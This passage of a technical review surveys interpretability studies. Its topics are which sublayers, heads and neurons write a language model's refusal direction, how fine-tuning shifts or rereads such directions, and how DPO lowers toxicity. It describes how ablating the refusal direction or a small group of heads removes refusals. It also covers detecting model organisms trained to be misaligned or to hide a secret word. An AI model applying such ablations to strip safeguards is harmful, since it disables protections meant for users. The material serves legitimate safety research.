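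A third reason is that the two percentages measure different things. A sublayer's contribution is the difference between what it writes along the direction on harmful and on harmless prompts, while ablation removes everything it writes along the direction. Siu and colleagues found that MLPs write along the refusal direction almost as much on harmless prompts as on harmful ones. If an MLP writes 5 units along the direction on harmful prompts and 4 on harmless ones, it contributes only 1 unit to the difference, but ablating it lowers the projection on harmful prompts by 5. Attention sublayers respond more to content, and several write along the direction on harmful prompts but write nothing along it, or write against it, on harmless ones.

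This could explain why attention sublayers make the largest single contributions in all four models, while MLPs outnumber them in every selected set. It could also explain why two MLPs in Qwen3-4B appear to oppose refusal but are needed in the selected set. For example, an MLP that writes 3 units on harmful prompts and 4 on harmless ones has a contribution of −1, yet ablating it still lowers the projection on harmful prompts by 3.

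Tan found a different pattern in the older Gemma 2B. Middle MLPs wrote much of the gap between harmful and harmless instructions, while attention contributed little, and a few attention sublayers reduced the gap. Neither study shows whether the results differ because of the models or because of the prompts.

The mixture of content-sensitive and constant writing may also affect which direction researchers find. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compares a refusal direction estimated from the output of an attention sublayer with one estimated from the accumulated residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the direction from the attention output helped the model resist attacks, but the one from the residual stream did not. Applying the same direction at either place had statistically indistinguishable effects, so the difference came from where the researchers estimated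 the direction.

### The coordinates of the direction

Siu and colleagues also asked how many of the residual stream's coordinates the refusal direction needs. They kept the direction's largest entries until these held 95% of its squared length, which took 51–54% of the coordinates. Ablation restricted to those coordinates had 97–102% of the full effect. When they rotated the direction at random and repeated the ablation with the same number of its largest coordinates, the effect fell to 0.6–11.2%. They conclude that refusal lies partly along the model's own coordinate axes, as one would expect if the residual stream has a privileged basis.

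Neither result is strong evidence for that conclusion. If a vector's entries follow a bell curve, the largest 55% of them hold 95% of its squared length, because small entries add very little. Siu and colleagues report that the entries of the refusal directions roughly follow a bell curve, apart from a few extreme values (one coordinate in Phi-4-mini and eight in Qwen3-4B). A figure of 51–54% is therefore only slightly lower than expected for a random direction. They also ablated only the coordinates with the smallest entries, which had 1–15% of the full effect. But those coordinates hold just 5–10% of the squared length, so ablating them would have a weak effect for any direction.

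The rotation test has a different problem, which is that Siu and colleagues rotated the direction but not the activations. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a randomly rotated vector is almost perpendicular to the original, so even ablating with all of its coordinates would leave refusal intact. A fairer test would rotate the activations as well, ablate using the largest half of the direction's rotated coordinates, and then rotate back. The bell-curve calculation suggests that about half the coordinates would be enough there too.

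The selected sublayers differed in which coordinates they wrote to most strongly, and those coordinates did not match the largest entries of the refusal direction. Any coordinate pattern in the direction therefore comes from the sum of the sublayers' writes and is not shared by the individual sublayers.

### Is refusal diffuse?

Siu and colleagues conclude from these experiments that refusal is "not diffusely encoded across a transformer" and that an identifiable mechanism assembles it. Their results rule out a perfectly even spread in some models. If every upstream sublayer wrote an equal share, the ten selected in Mistral-Small-3.2 would write 29% of the direction, but they actually write at least half. In Gemma-2-2B, however, an equal spread would give the selected sublayers 48%, close to the bottom of the 50–63% range across the four models. The sublayers that the search discarded write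 the remaining 37–50%.

Side effects are better evidence for a distinct mechanism. Removing the direction from every upstream sublayer lowered Phi-4-mini's score on a general knowledge test by 22 points, while removing it from the selected set lowered the score by 2. But the second intervention also left about half the coordinates unchanged, so it isn't clear which restriction limited the loss. The other three models lost less than 2 points under either intervention.

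The larger problem is the size of the unit. A third of all upstream sublayers is a sizable fraction, and each sublayer has many parts. The 11 selected in Phi-4-mini contain 48 heads and 73,728 neurons, and the ten in Mistral-Small-3.2 contain 64 heads and 262,144 neurons. A few of these parts might write nearly all of the direction, or tens of thousands might contribute to it. An experiment that treats a whole sublayer as one component can't distinguish these cases.

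### Heads

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, scanned individual heads to learn whether models refuse unanswerable questions in the same way as unsafe ones. They wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set has one prompt about something invented or unverifiable, one about something real but sensitive, and a counterpart to each that a model should answer. They computed one refusal direction for unanswerable questions and another for unsafe requests. At the layer where the two agreed best, their cosine was 0.70–0.79 across six models. The team calls the direction halfway between the two the common refusal direction.

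They then scored every head by how much it contributes along this direction in three of the models, which were fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Most heads scored close to zero. Removing the five highest-scoring heads lowered the projection more than removing randomly chosen heads did, and patching the same five into answerable prompts raised it. The top heads were in late layers in the Llama and Qwen models but spread over much of the network in Gemma.

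This is evidence that some heads write far more of the direction than others. It doesn't show that five heads write most of it, since the many scores near zero could add up to more. The test measured the projection rather than whether the model refused, and Son and colleagues say it does not establish a complete circuit.

Heads can also push against refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) examined reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. It passed each head's output separately to a classifier trained to detect refusal, and found that a small fraction of heads pushed strongly towards compliance.

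For evidence about actual refusals, the best source is Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, who intervened on groups of heads in two of the models that Siu and colleagues had studied. In Phi-4-mini, human annotators judged 33 answers to safety-related prompts under each condition:

| Heads Frank intervened on | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The strongest single head | 32 |
| Five heads in one layer | 30 |
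| Seven heads in another layer | 30 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| An earlier selection of 26 heads | 14 |

The group of ten is about 1.3% of Phi-4-mini's 768 heads, which is much more concentrated than a third of all sublayers. The effect depends on which heads are in the group, not just how many, since the 26-head group had less effect than the group of ten. No single head had much effect, and neither did the heads of a single layer.

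The result did not hold for Gemma-2-2B. Intervening on heads in several layers reduced refusals only from 30 out of 30 to 29, by an automated count. Frank describes the mechanism as "sparse without being pointlike", which fits Phi-4-mini better than Gemma.

A small group of heads can control refusal without writing most of the direction. Frank studied how Qwen3-8B handles prompts on topics that are politically sensitive in China and found one head that seemed to start the refusal process. This head contributed less than 1% of the signal that favours refusal at the model's output, ranking 292nd of 1,152 heads, so selecting heads by contribution would have missed it. Yet removing it reduced what five of six later heads wrote. The ten heads in Phi-4-mini may similarly cause many other components to write the direction, including the MLPs that make up most of the selected set in that model.

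### Neurons

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, counted safety neurons by comparing two versions of each model. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B to follow instructions, then trained them further with DPO to avoid harmful answers. They ranked all MLP neurons by how much their activations differed between the two stages. As the less safe version wrote an answer, they replaced the activations of its top-ranked neurons with those from the safer version at every token. A separate model scored how harmful the answers were.

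Copying more neurons gradually improved safety. With about 20,000 copied, the instruction-following model reached over 90% of the DPO model's safety score. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons, matched layer by layer, had no effect, so the ranking had identified neurons that affect safety.

Chen and colleagues call these neurons sparse, and 20,000 is only 5.7% of the neurons in Llama-2-7B and 2.9% of those in Gemma-7B. But that is still far too many to examine one by one, and because the improvement is gradual, there is no natural point at which to cut the list. Their training method could only rescale the activations of MLP neurons, leaving all the original weights unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning can also change attention weights, so it might distribute the behavior differently across components. And because they ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, without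 considering the direction of their outputs, the 20,000 may include many that write nothing along the refusal direction.

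## What fine-tuning changes along a direction

Most of the refusal experiments examined a single chat model. They identify components that write to the refusal direction, but they don't show what fine-tuning changed, since the base model may have the same direction and the same components writing to it. A behavior also depends on how later components use the signal in the residual stream, and fine-tuning can change that too.

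### Three ways to get the same change in behavior

Let p(x) be the projection on a direction for input x, measured at some layer, and let f be the function by which the remaining layers turn that projection into behavior. A fine-tuned model, marked with primes, can differ from its base model in three ways:

- **Offset:** p′(x) = p(x) + c, with the same c for every input.
- **Writing:** p′(x) = p(x) + c(x), where the shift is large on some inputs and small or absent on others.
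- **Reading:** p′(x) = p(x), but f′ differs from f.

Suppose a base model refuses when the projection reaches 6. Harmless requests give a projection of 1 and harmful ones give 4, so it refuses neither. Here are three models that fine-tuning could produce from it:

| Model | Harmless | Harmful | Refuses at | Extra projection needed to refuse a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
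| Offset of 3 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Stronger writing on harmful requests | 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Changed reading | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

All three fine-tuned models refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones, but we can tell them apart by their projections onto the direction. In the base model, the projections of harmful and harmless requests differ by 3. An offset shifts all the projections equally, so the gap stays at 3, while stronger writing along the direction increases it to 6. If fine-tuning changed only how the model reads the direction, the projections stay the same as in the base model.

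Another test is cross-model patching, which copies the fine-tuned model's projection into the base model. This makes the base model refuse harmful requests in the offset and writing cases, but has no effect in the reading case. Activation addition is less informative because it doesn't distinguish the offset model from the model with changed reading. Both start refusing harmless requests when 2 is added to the projection. Raising every projection by 3 has the same effect on the output as lowering the threshold by 3, so the two models can't be distinguished without examining their internals.

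In a real model, f also depends on the rest of the residual stream, so fine-tuning may seem to have changed how the model reads one direction when it actually shifted activations along another.

### An offset on every input

The best evidence for offsets comes from the Activation Difference Lens, which *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduced. This method averages activation differences over unrelated web text at the middle layer, separately for each of the first five tokens. If these averages reveal the subject of the fine-tuning data, the model must be shifting its activations towards that subject even when the text is about something else.

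The researchers applied the method to 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, such as ones about baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Six had become more broadly misaligned after training on harmful advice, six had learned to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one had developed a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

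To see what an offset represented, the researchers added it at every token while the organism answered ordinary prompts, scaling it up as far as they could while the text stayed coherent. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving organism wrote about "a cozy cat coffee", and an organism trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks. They also inserted the offset into a prompt meant to make the model name the concept the offset represents. Depending on the organism type and model, 20% to 80% of the 20 most probable tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data.

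They then gave these tokens and steered answers to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each organism had been trained for. The agent could also send five prompts to the organism and its original model. It identified at least the broad subject for 91% of the organisms, while an agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The first agent gave a more detailed description, scoring at least 4 out of 5, for 30% of the organisms, compared with 1% for the second.

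The steering experiment amplified an offset the organism already had, so it doesn't show that adding the offset to the original model would reproduce everything the organism had learned. To test whether the organism used the offset, the researchers replaced the organism's projection on that direction with the original model's. This made predictions of the fine-tuning data worse in all three models they tested, and predictions of ordinary web text better in two of them. They therefore regard the offset as a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time.

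Results from mixing in other data support this explanation. Adding one ordinary passage for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a score above 2. Mixing also had a drawback, most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B, which learned the false facts less well.

Ordinary chat training left little or no readable offset, and the researchers warn that narrow organisms may be unrealistic stand-ins for chat models. In another test, they subtracted the activations of the base model instead of those of the chat model the organism was made from. The difference then also included all of the chat training, yet the agent still identified the narrow subject about as accurately. A method that works well on organisms might therefore fail on the more varied changes that chat training produces.

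An average also can't show that an offset is constant. A mean shift of 3 could come from a shift of 3 on every passage, or from a shift of 30 on one passage in ten and none on the rest. Only the spread across passages would distinguish the two cases. Even in these organisms the shift varies somewhat by position, since the traces tended to be weaker at later tokens.

### Refusal before chat training

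If chat training mainly makes a model write a refusal signal more strongly, the base model should already have some of that signal and should respond when it is increased. Arditi and colleagues found that base models do express the refusal direction, and *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that it also leads some of them to refuse. Three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both base and chat models refused only 3% of harmless requests.

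The team then transferred refusal directions from chat models to their base models. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, adding the chat model's direction made the base model refuse more often, and ablating it almost eliminated refusals. The later layers of these base models could therefore already turn the direction into a refusal. This fits the idea that chat training strengthens an existing mechanism. But the team could choose how strongly to add the direction, so the experiment doesn't show how much more of it the chat model writes than the base model does.

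Du and colleagues tested the opposite transfer, from base to chat, and it mostly failed. They computed a refusal direction in each base model and used it to steer the chat version. The table gives the share of answers that began with a refusal phrase:

| Chat model | Intervention | Unmodified | Chat model's own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Add, harmless requests | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
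| Gemma-2-9B | Remove, harmful requests | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Add, harmless requests | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Remove, harmful requests | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B | Add, harmless requests | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B | Remove, harmful requests | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. Their results for Qwen only partly support this, since removing the base model's direction eliminated most refusals. The poor results for addition may be due to vector length. Du and colleagues added each difference-in-means vector at its original length, so if the base model separates harmful from harmless requests less widely, its vector is shorter and has a weaker effect. But length doesn't affect ablation, which also failed in Gemma and Llama. In Gemma, both directions came from layer 23 and the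 last token of the prompt, so a mismatch in layer or position can't explain the failure there either.

Although both teams studied Gemma 2 9B, their results don't contradict each other. Suppose the chat model's refusal direction is u, and the base model's direction b has a cosine of only 0.2 with it:

b = 0.2u + 0.98v

Here v is perpendicular to u. Because a difference-in-means vector includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts, v might reflect the subject or tone of harmful requests. Suppose also that the later layers of the base model respond to both u and v, while those of the chat model respond only to u.

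Adding 10b to the chat model then raises its projection on u by only 2, which may be too little to cause a refusal. Removing b from an activation of 10u leaves 9.6 along u, so the chat model still refuses. Adding 10u to the base model gives its later layers the full signal, and removing u can stop the base model from refusing if v alone isn't enough to reach the threshold. The chat direction then controls refusal in the base model, but the base direction doesn't control it in the chat model, even though cosine similarity is symmetric.

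This is only a possible explanation, since neither team isolated v or measured how each model responds to it. A simple rotation of the refusal direction would fit the results less well. If chat training had only rotated u to a direction that the base model didn't use, the chat model's vector should have failed in the base model.

LLaMA 1 7B, the third model in the experiments by Kissane and colleagues, behaved differently. Its training data predates ChatGPT, so it should contain no ChatGPT refusals. The base model refused about half of the harmful requests, but ablation didn't stop these refusals. In Vicuna, its chat version, ablating the chat direction worked, but ablating the base direction didn't. Newer base models may have learned chat-style refusals from text written by ChatGPT, so a refusal mechanism that exists before fine-tuning doesn't necessarily come from ordinary human text. LLaMA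 1 was also less capable, which may account for some of the difference.

Du and colleagues also tested a second fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, trained only on example conversations. Adding the base model's direction made this version refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 59% for the base model and 8% for Meta's chat model. The researchers suggest that preference training later reduced the chat model's tendency to refuse. But the two fine-tuned models were trained separately from the same base model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. It does show that adding the same vector at the same layer can have very different effects in related models. The models may use the direction differently, or they may start at different distances from the same threshold for refusing.

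### The same information, read differently

To tell a change in the signal from a change in how a model reads it, an experimenter has to check that the information was already there. Laubrock (2026) did this in *Represented but misread* by having models judge statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" true or false. Laubrock then trained a probe, a linear classifier, on the activations at the end of the prompt and compared its judgments with the models'. The measure was d′, which is 0 at chance and negative when a model ranks false statements as truer than true ones. With 748 pairs of statements, its maximum was 4.54.

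The probe reached that maximum in the base versions of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, two open models whose developers released checkpoints from each stage of training. The models' own answers scored only 0.80 and −0.88. After supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, those scores rose to 3.36 and 4.54. The base models already contained the information needed but did not use it properly in their answers.

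Laubrock then copied activations from the fine-tuned checkpoint into the base model to test whether the improvement came from better encoding of the statement at its own tokens or arose at the tokens after it, which collect information from the statement through attention. At layer 16 of 32, copying the activations at the later tokens raised d′ from 0.63 to 3.26 in OLMo 2 and from −0.87 to 4.15 in Apertus. Copying the activations at the statement's own tokens raised d′ only to 1.51 in OLMo 2 and had no effect in Apertus.

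The division was less clear at earlier layers. When Laubrock patched OLMo 2 at layer 12, the statement's activations alone transferred 82% of the improvement, and the base model's upper layers used them correctly. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how OLMo 2 encodes negation as well as what happens afterwards. In Apertus and two Gemma 3 models, the statement's activations transferred at most 19–45%. Laubrock also cautions that the activations after the statement contain everything those positions gathered at lower layers. A patch therefore shows where the difference is at that layer, but not which computation produced it.

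A second task asked whether a human or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two kinds of text well in all six model families, but the models' answers did not, and post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, patching the tokens after the text at layer 16 again transferred the change, while patching the text itself did not. The weights responsible were not confined to the upper layers. When Laubrock joined the first eight layers of fine-tuned Apertus to the remaining 24 layers of its base model, the combined model lost the base model's ability to distinguish the texts, with d′ falling from 0.43 to −0.50. This is below the fine-tuned model's −0.04, so joining the two networks may itself have had some effect.

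In a more direct test, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 conversations plus about 2,000 authorship judgments of news articles. Discrimination (d′) on new articles reached 4.28 with correct labels and 0.13 with random labels. Yet probes trained on the base model's activations for the texts worked almost equally well in the fine-tuned model, and vice versa, so fine-tuning had apparently changed the encoding of the texts very little.

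The fine-tuned model did worse than chance on short chat messages, with a d′ of −0.58. Laubrock explained this using a probe trained on news articles in the base model, which also ranked the chat messages in the wrong order. The probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the fine-tuned model's answers to individual messages, compared with only 0.04 for a model trained on random labels. Training on the correct labels had apparently taught the model to base its answers on a signal that the base model already carried, even for texts where that signal was misleading.

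This experiment comes closest, of those here, to a pure change in reading. It does not identify the direction the fine-tuned model reads. It also does not explain the effect of the developers' own post-training, because fine-tuning on the conversations alone did not reproduce the drop in performance.

### Learning when to use an ability

Reasoning models show how closely reading and writing are connected. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild the difference between a base model and a reasoning model from a few directions. They sorted the sentences in the reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 categories by the kind of reasoning step each performs. For each category, they trained a vector to add to the base model's activations, which made the base model more likely to continue as the reasoning model would.

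In a hybrid of the two models, the base model writes the answer with its weights unchanged. Whenever the models predict different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determine which kind of step comes next, and the hybrid adds the vector for that kind of step to the base model's activations.

Across three mathematics tests, the hybrids closed 76% of the accuracy gap between base models and reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, although they steered only about 5–12% of tokens. In the largest of these pairs, the base model solved 69.5% of school mathematics problems, the hybrid 95.5% and the reasoning model 97.2%. Picking the vector's category at random cut the share of the gap closed from about 77% to 20–28% in the two pairs tested.

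Timing also mattered. Steering at random positions recovered 28% of the gap in the larger pair, and in the smaller pair it did worse than the unsteered base model. The difference is therefore better described as a change in when the model writes the signal than as a constant offset. The base model can already respond to each vector but doesn't produce the signal at the right time.

For reasoning models trained to imitate another model's written reasoning, the hybrids closed only about a tenth of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use existing abilities, while imitation teaches it new ones. They acknowledge that their method may have failed to find good vectors for the imitation-trained models. The hybrids also relied heavily on the reasoning model, which determined when to intervene and supplied the training targets for the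 vectors. Their success shows that the base model can perform these steps when steered, but not that the reasoning model uses the same directions internally.

### Where the difference lies

Even if fine-tuning changes only when a signal appears, some component must respond differently to the preceding text. That component reads one direction differently and so writes another differently. A change in reading at layer 10 can therefore appear as a change in writing at layer 20. Any claim that a difference lies in the writers or the readers has to specify both the direction and the layer.

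An offset comes from a shift in the average output of the components that write along the direction. Later layers would respond in exactly the same way whether this constant vector came from one component or a thousand. A list of contributions therefore describes how a particular model produces the offset, but the behavior doesn't require that arrangement. Fine-tuning could also have produced the same behavior without any offset, by changing the thresholds of the components that read the direction.

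When fine-tuning strengthens writing along the direction or triggers new writing, the difference between the models also lies in the components that write along it. Changes to those components' own weights may account for very little of the difference, as Zhu and colleagues found in their reinforcement learning experiment. Ranking components by contribution would find the ones that carry the difference, but the change that triggered it could be in an earlier component that writes nothing along the direction.

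If fine-tuning changes only how later components read the direction, every component's contribution to it is the same in both models, so comparing contributions finds no difference. Finding the difference requires comparing how the later components respond to the same signal. In Laubrock's results for OLMo 2, fine-tuning changed both the encoding of the negated statement and what later tokens read from it.

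## Toxicity after preference training: neurons that pull both ways

Two teams have studied how DPO makes language models write less toxic text, and their results give the clearest neuron-by-neuron comparison of models before and after fine-tuning. To measure toxicity, researchers give a model the start of a text that tends to lead to insults or obscenities and score its continuation with an automatic classifier.

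### The earlier explanation

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, and Llama 2 7B. They trained a linear probe to tell toxic online comments from harmless ones, using the last layer's residual stream averaged over all tokens. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly, and they used its weights as a toxicity direction. They then looked for MLP neurons whose output vectors had the highest cosine similarity with this direction. Many of these vectors make swear words, insults or sexual terms more probable, and their neurons became known as toxic neurons.

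For DPO, the team made 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. The preferred continuation in each pair was GPT-2's ordinary one. They produced the rejected one by using the probe to push GPT-2's activations towards toxicity as it wrote. Training lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 test prompts from 0.453 to 0.208 in GPT-2 and from 0.359 to 0.138 in Llama 2.

The toxic neurons' output vectors hardly changed, but the neurons became less active. In GPT-2, the residual stream that reached them had shifted by a similar amount on each test prompt, away from the region that activates them. Lee and colleagues traced this shift to neurons in earlier layers. Many of these neurons' output vectors had moved slightly in the opposite direction, but they still contributed to the shift because GPT-2's activation function gives inactive neurons a small negative activation instead of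 zero. If a neuron has an activation of −0.1 and its output vector changes by −0.02 along the direction of the shift, the neuron adds +0.002 in that direction. The team did not see this pattern in Llama 2, where the gates in the MLP layers reduced the toxic neurons' activations instead.

On this account, many neurons in GPT-2 contribute to the offset, which lowers toxicity by reducing the activation of the few neurons that respond to it. The team measured the direction in which the output vectors moved but not how much of the offset those movements produced, so the offset's origin is less certain than its existence.

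They also reactivated a few toxic neurons in the trained models. Toxicity returned to its original level in GPT-2 and rose partway back in Llama 2, so DPO had not removed the ability to write toxic text. The experiment doesn't show that DPO reduced toxicity by quieting those neurons, since activating them strongly enough would probably produce toxic text either way.

### Patching the toxic neurons

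Yang and colleagues tested the explanation by giving the original model's toxic neurons the activations they have after DPO. They used GPT-2 Medium and the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, with a new probe for each model. They took the test prompts and the method for making the training pairs from the earlier study but scored toxicity with a different classifier, so the two studies' scores are not directly comparable.

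In each model, they chose the 256 neurons whose output vectors were most closely aligned with the probe and set each one's activation to its average after DPO. This patch recovered 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2, 16% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. Patching only the neurons whose output vectors clearly promoted toxic words, between 3 and 59 per model, recovered 0.4% to 20%. Reducing the activation of toxic neurons therefore explains only a small part of the drop in toxicity.

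Even so, the effect is unevenly spread, and these 256 neurons contribute far more than average. They make up 0.26% of the MLP neurons in GPT-2 and 0.06% in Mistral. Their share of the effect is about 90 times their share of the neurons in GPT-2, about 300 times in Mistral, and 23 times in Gemma, where the ratio is lowest.

The share also depends on how researchers calculate it. Two earlier versions of the study measured toxic neurons' share of the fall in projection onto the probe, rather than the fall in toxicity scores. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* reported 31.8%, and Yang et al. (2024), in *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO*, reported 4.9%.

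### Four groups of neurons

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues looked at the 52–58% of MLP neurons whose outputs had moved away from toxicity. They set aside the others, whose outputs had moved towards it.

A neuron's projection on the toxicity direction r is its activation times w·r, where w is its output vector. Because w barely changed, the projection could fall in four ways. The team labeled each neuron T (toxic-aligned) or A (anti-toxic) for its output vector, and P (positive) or N (negative) for its activation before DPO. The examples below use w·r = 0.5 for toxic-aligned neurons and −0.5 for anti-toxic ones. The last four columns give each group's share of the neurons that moved away from toxicity.

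| Group | Example activation | Example projection | GPT-2 | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP | 2 → 1.8 | 1.0 → 0.9 | 7% | 25% | 29% | 30% |
| TN | −0.2 → −0.4 | −0.1 → −0.2 | 39% | 24% | 21% | 20% |
| AP | 2 → 2.2 | −1.0 → −1.1 | 3% | 25% | 21% | 20% |
| AN | −0.4 → −0.2 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 51% | 26% | 29% | 30% |

The toxic neurons in the earlier explanation belong to the TP group. The other groups show that a model can also become less toxic when anti-toxic neurons become more active or when neurons with negative activations change.

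Yang and colleagues stress that the same four groups appear in every model, and that each group's activations shift according to its alignment with the probe. Both results follow from the definitions. If w is fixed, any neuron whose projection falls must belong to one of the four groups, and its activation must fall if it is toxic-aligned and rise if it is anti-toxic. The definitions don't determine the share of neurons in each group. In the three larger models the shares are fairly close to 25%, about what assigning neurons to the groups at random would give. GPT-2 differs because 87% of its neurons had negative activations to begin with.

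The team attributes the negative activations to smooth activation functions, which turn negative inputs into small negative outputs. This fits GPT-2, but the three larger models have gated MLPs, in which a neuron's activation is the product of a gate and a second number that can be positive or negative. That would explain why half of their neurons have negative activations, and it means many of those neurons may be strongly active.

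There is also little sign that DPO lowered the activations of toxic-aligned neurons more than those of other neurons. The correlation between a neuron's change in activation and its cosine similarity with the probe was only 0.001 to 0.004, and Yang and colleagues call the activation changes "largely random".

A tiny correlation can still matter among hundreds of thousands of neurons, since aligned movements add up faster than unrelated ones. For N neurons with a correlation of ρ, the net movement is about ρ√N times what random changes would typically produce. This ratio is about 1.3 for GPT-2, 0.7 for Llama and 2.0 for both Gemma and Mistral. The estimate is rough because it ignores differences in the length of the output vectors and assumes that the average change and the average cosine are close to zero. The majorities of 52–58% suggest a weak common tendency. If the neurons were independent,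 chance would rarely move the figure more than half a point from 50%, but they are not independent because they read the same residual stream.

Both teams suspect that the changes are small and scattered because training penalizes departures from the original model's predictions. Many slight changes might lower toxicity while affecting predictions on other text less than a few large ones would. Neither team reports testing this by training a model without the penalty.

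### Patching the four groups

Yang and colleagues then patched the groups into the original models, adding one group at a time. The table gives the average toxicity score, where 1 means the classifier assigns a 100% probability that a text is toxic.

| Change to the original model | GPT-2 | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
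| Patch 256 toxic neurons | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Patch TP | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| Patch TP and AN | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| Patch TP, AN and TN | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
| Patch all four groups | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| Patch the neurons that moved towards toxicity | 0.853 | 0.536 | 0.686 | 0.611 |
| Subtract the toxicity direction | 0.310 | 0.335 | 0.260 | 0.350 |

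Patching all four groups lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less in Llama and Gemma. The effects of single groups are harder to read from the table because the groups were added one after another, and a different order might have given different reductions. In Llama the groups are almost equal in size, yet adding TP first lowered the score by 0.008 and adding AP last lowered it by 0.113. In Mistral, patching about 70,000 TP neurons had a tenth of the effect of patching the 256 toxic neurons, so the effects don't add up neuron by neuron.

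The bigger problem is that the team selected every neuron whose projection on the toxicity direction had fallen and left out the rest. Patching them moves the model away from toxicity almost by construction. Even if training had changed every neuron at random, about half would have moved away from toxicity, and patching only that half could also lower the score.

Another of the team's experiments supports this concern. They changed the activations of 55% of neurons by 1% each, always in the direction that lowered the projection, using no information from the DPO models. Toxicity fell to 0.203 in GPT-2, 0.241 in Llama, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.125 in Mistral, matching or beating DPO in every model. This is good evidence that many tiny, aligned changes can add up to a large change in behavior. It also means that reproducing DPO's effect with a set of neurons doesn't by itself show how DPO works.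 The effects of the changes don't simply add up, though, since changing 50% of neurons by 5% each worked less well in all four models.

A fairer test would patch all the MLP neurons at once, including those that moved towards toxicity. The team did not report this test, but the table allows a rough estimate. In GPT-2, patching the four groups lowered the score by 0.406, and patching the remaining neurons raised it by 0.308. If these effects simply added, patching every neuron would lower the score by 0.098, or 29% of the effect of DPO. The same calculation gives 12% for Gemma, 70% for Llama and 84% for Mistral. The real figures could be quite different, since the effects of the separate groups were not strictly additive. But the estimates are consistent with a large contribution from something other than the MLP activations, such as attention heads, which the team neither measured nor patched.

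The patches also set each neuron to a single value, averaged over all the test prompts and 20 generated tokens per prompt, so they could not reproduce changes that depend on the context. Fixing half of a model's neurons at constant values should badly damage its predictions, but Llama's log perplexity, a measure of prediction error on ordinary text, stayed at 1.94. The intervention may have been milder than its description suggests, for instance a shift of each activation by its average change.

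The projections are also hard to interpret because the team trained the probe on the last layer but used it to measure neurons in every layer. Later components can transform what an early neuron writes, so its projection on a last-layer direction may be a poor measure of its eventual effect. Net movement was negligible in roughly the first ten layers and tended to grow after that. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of probe may account for part of this trend.

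### How much one direction reproduces

The last row of the table comes from a much simpler intervention. At every token, the team subtracted a fixed multiple of the probe's vector from the residual stream at the last layer. They treated this as a baseline, but it also allows a calculation of how much of DPO's effect a single direction can reproduce. For GPT-2 the share is

(0.545 − 0.310) / (0.545 − 0.210) ≈ 70%

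The stronger setting in the table below comes from an appendix, in which the team increased the multiple.

| Intervention | GPT-2 | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 256 toxic neurons | 24% | 3% | 2.5% | 16% |
| Patch all four groups | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |
| Subtract the direction, chosen strength | 70% | 63% | 94% | 50% |
| Subtract the direction, stronger | 88% | 90% | 98% | 59% |

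The figures for Mistral are slightly uncertain because the paper gives Mistral's DPO score as 0.191 in one table and 0.221 in another. Using the higher score would raise the direction's share at the chosen strength from 50% to 55%. In Gemma, subtracting one vector worked exactly as well as patching about 124,000 neurons.

These shares depend on the multiple, which the team chose to preserve fluency. Log perplexity at that setting was somewhat higher than after DPO in every model, though only slightly in Llama (2.72 against 2.69). The stronger setting raised it to 3.53 in Llama. One direction can therefore produce between half and nearly all of the reduction in toxicity, with fluency not much worse than after DPO.

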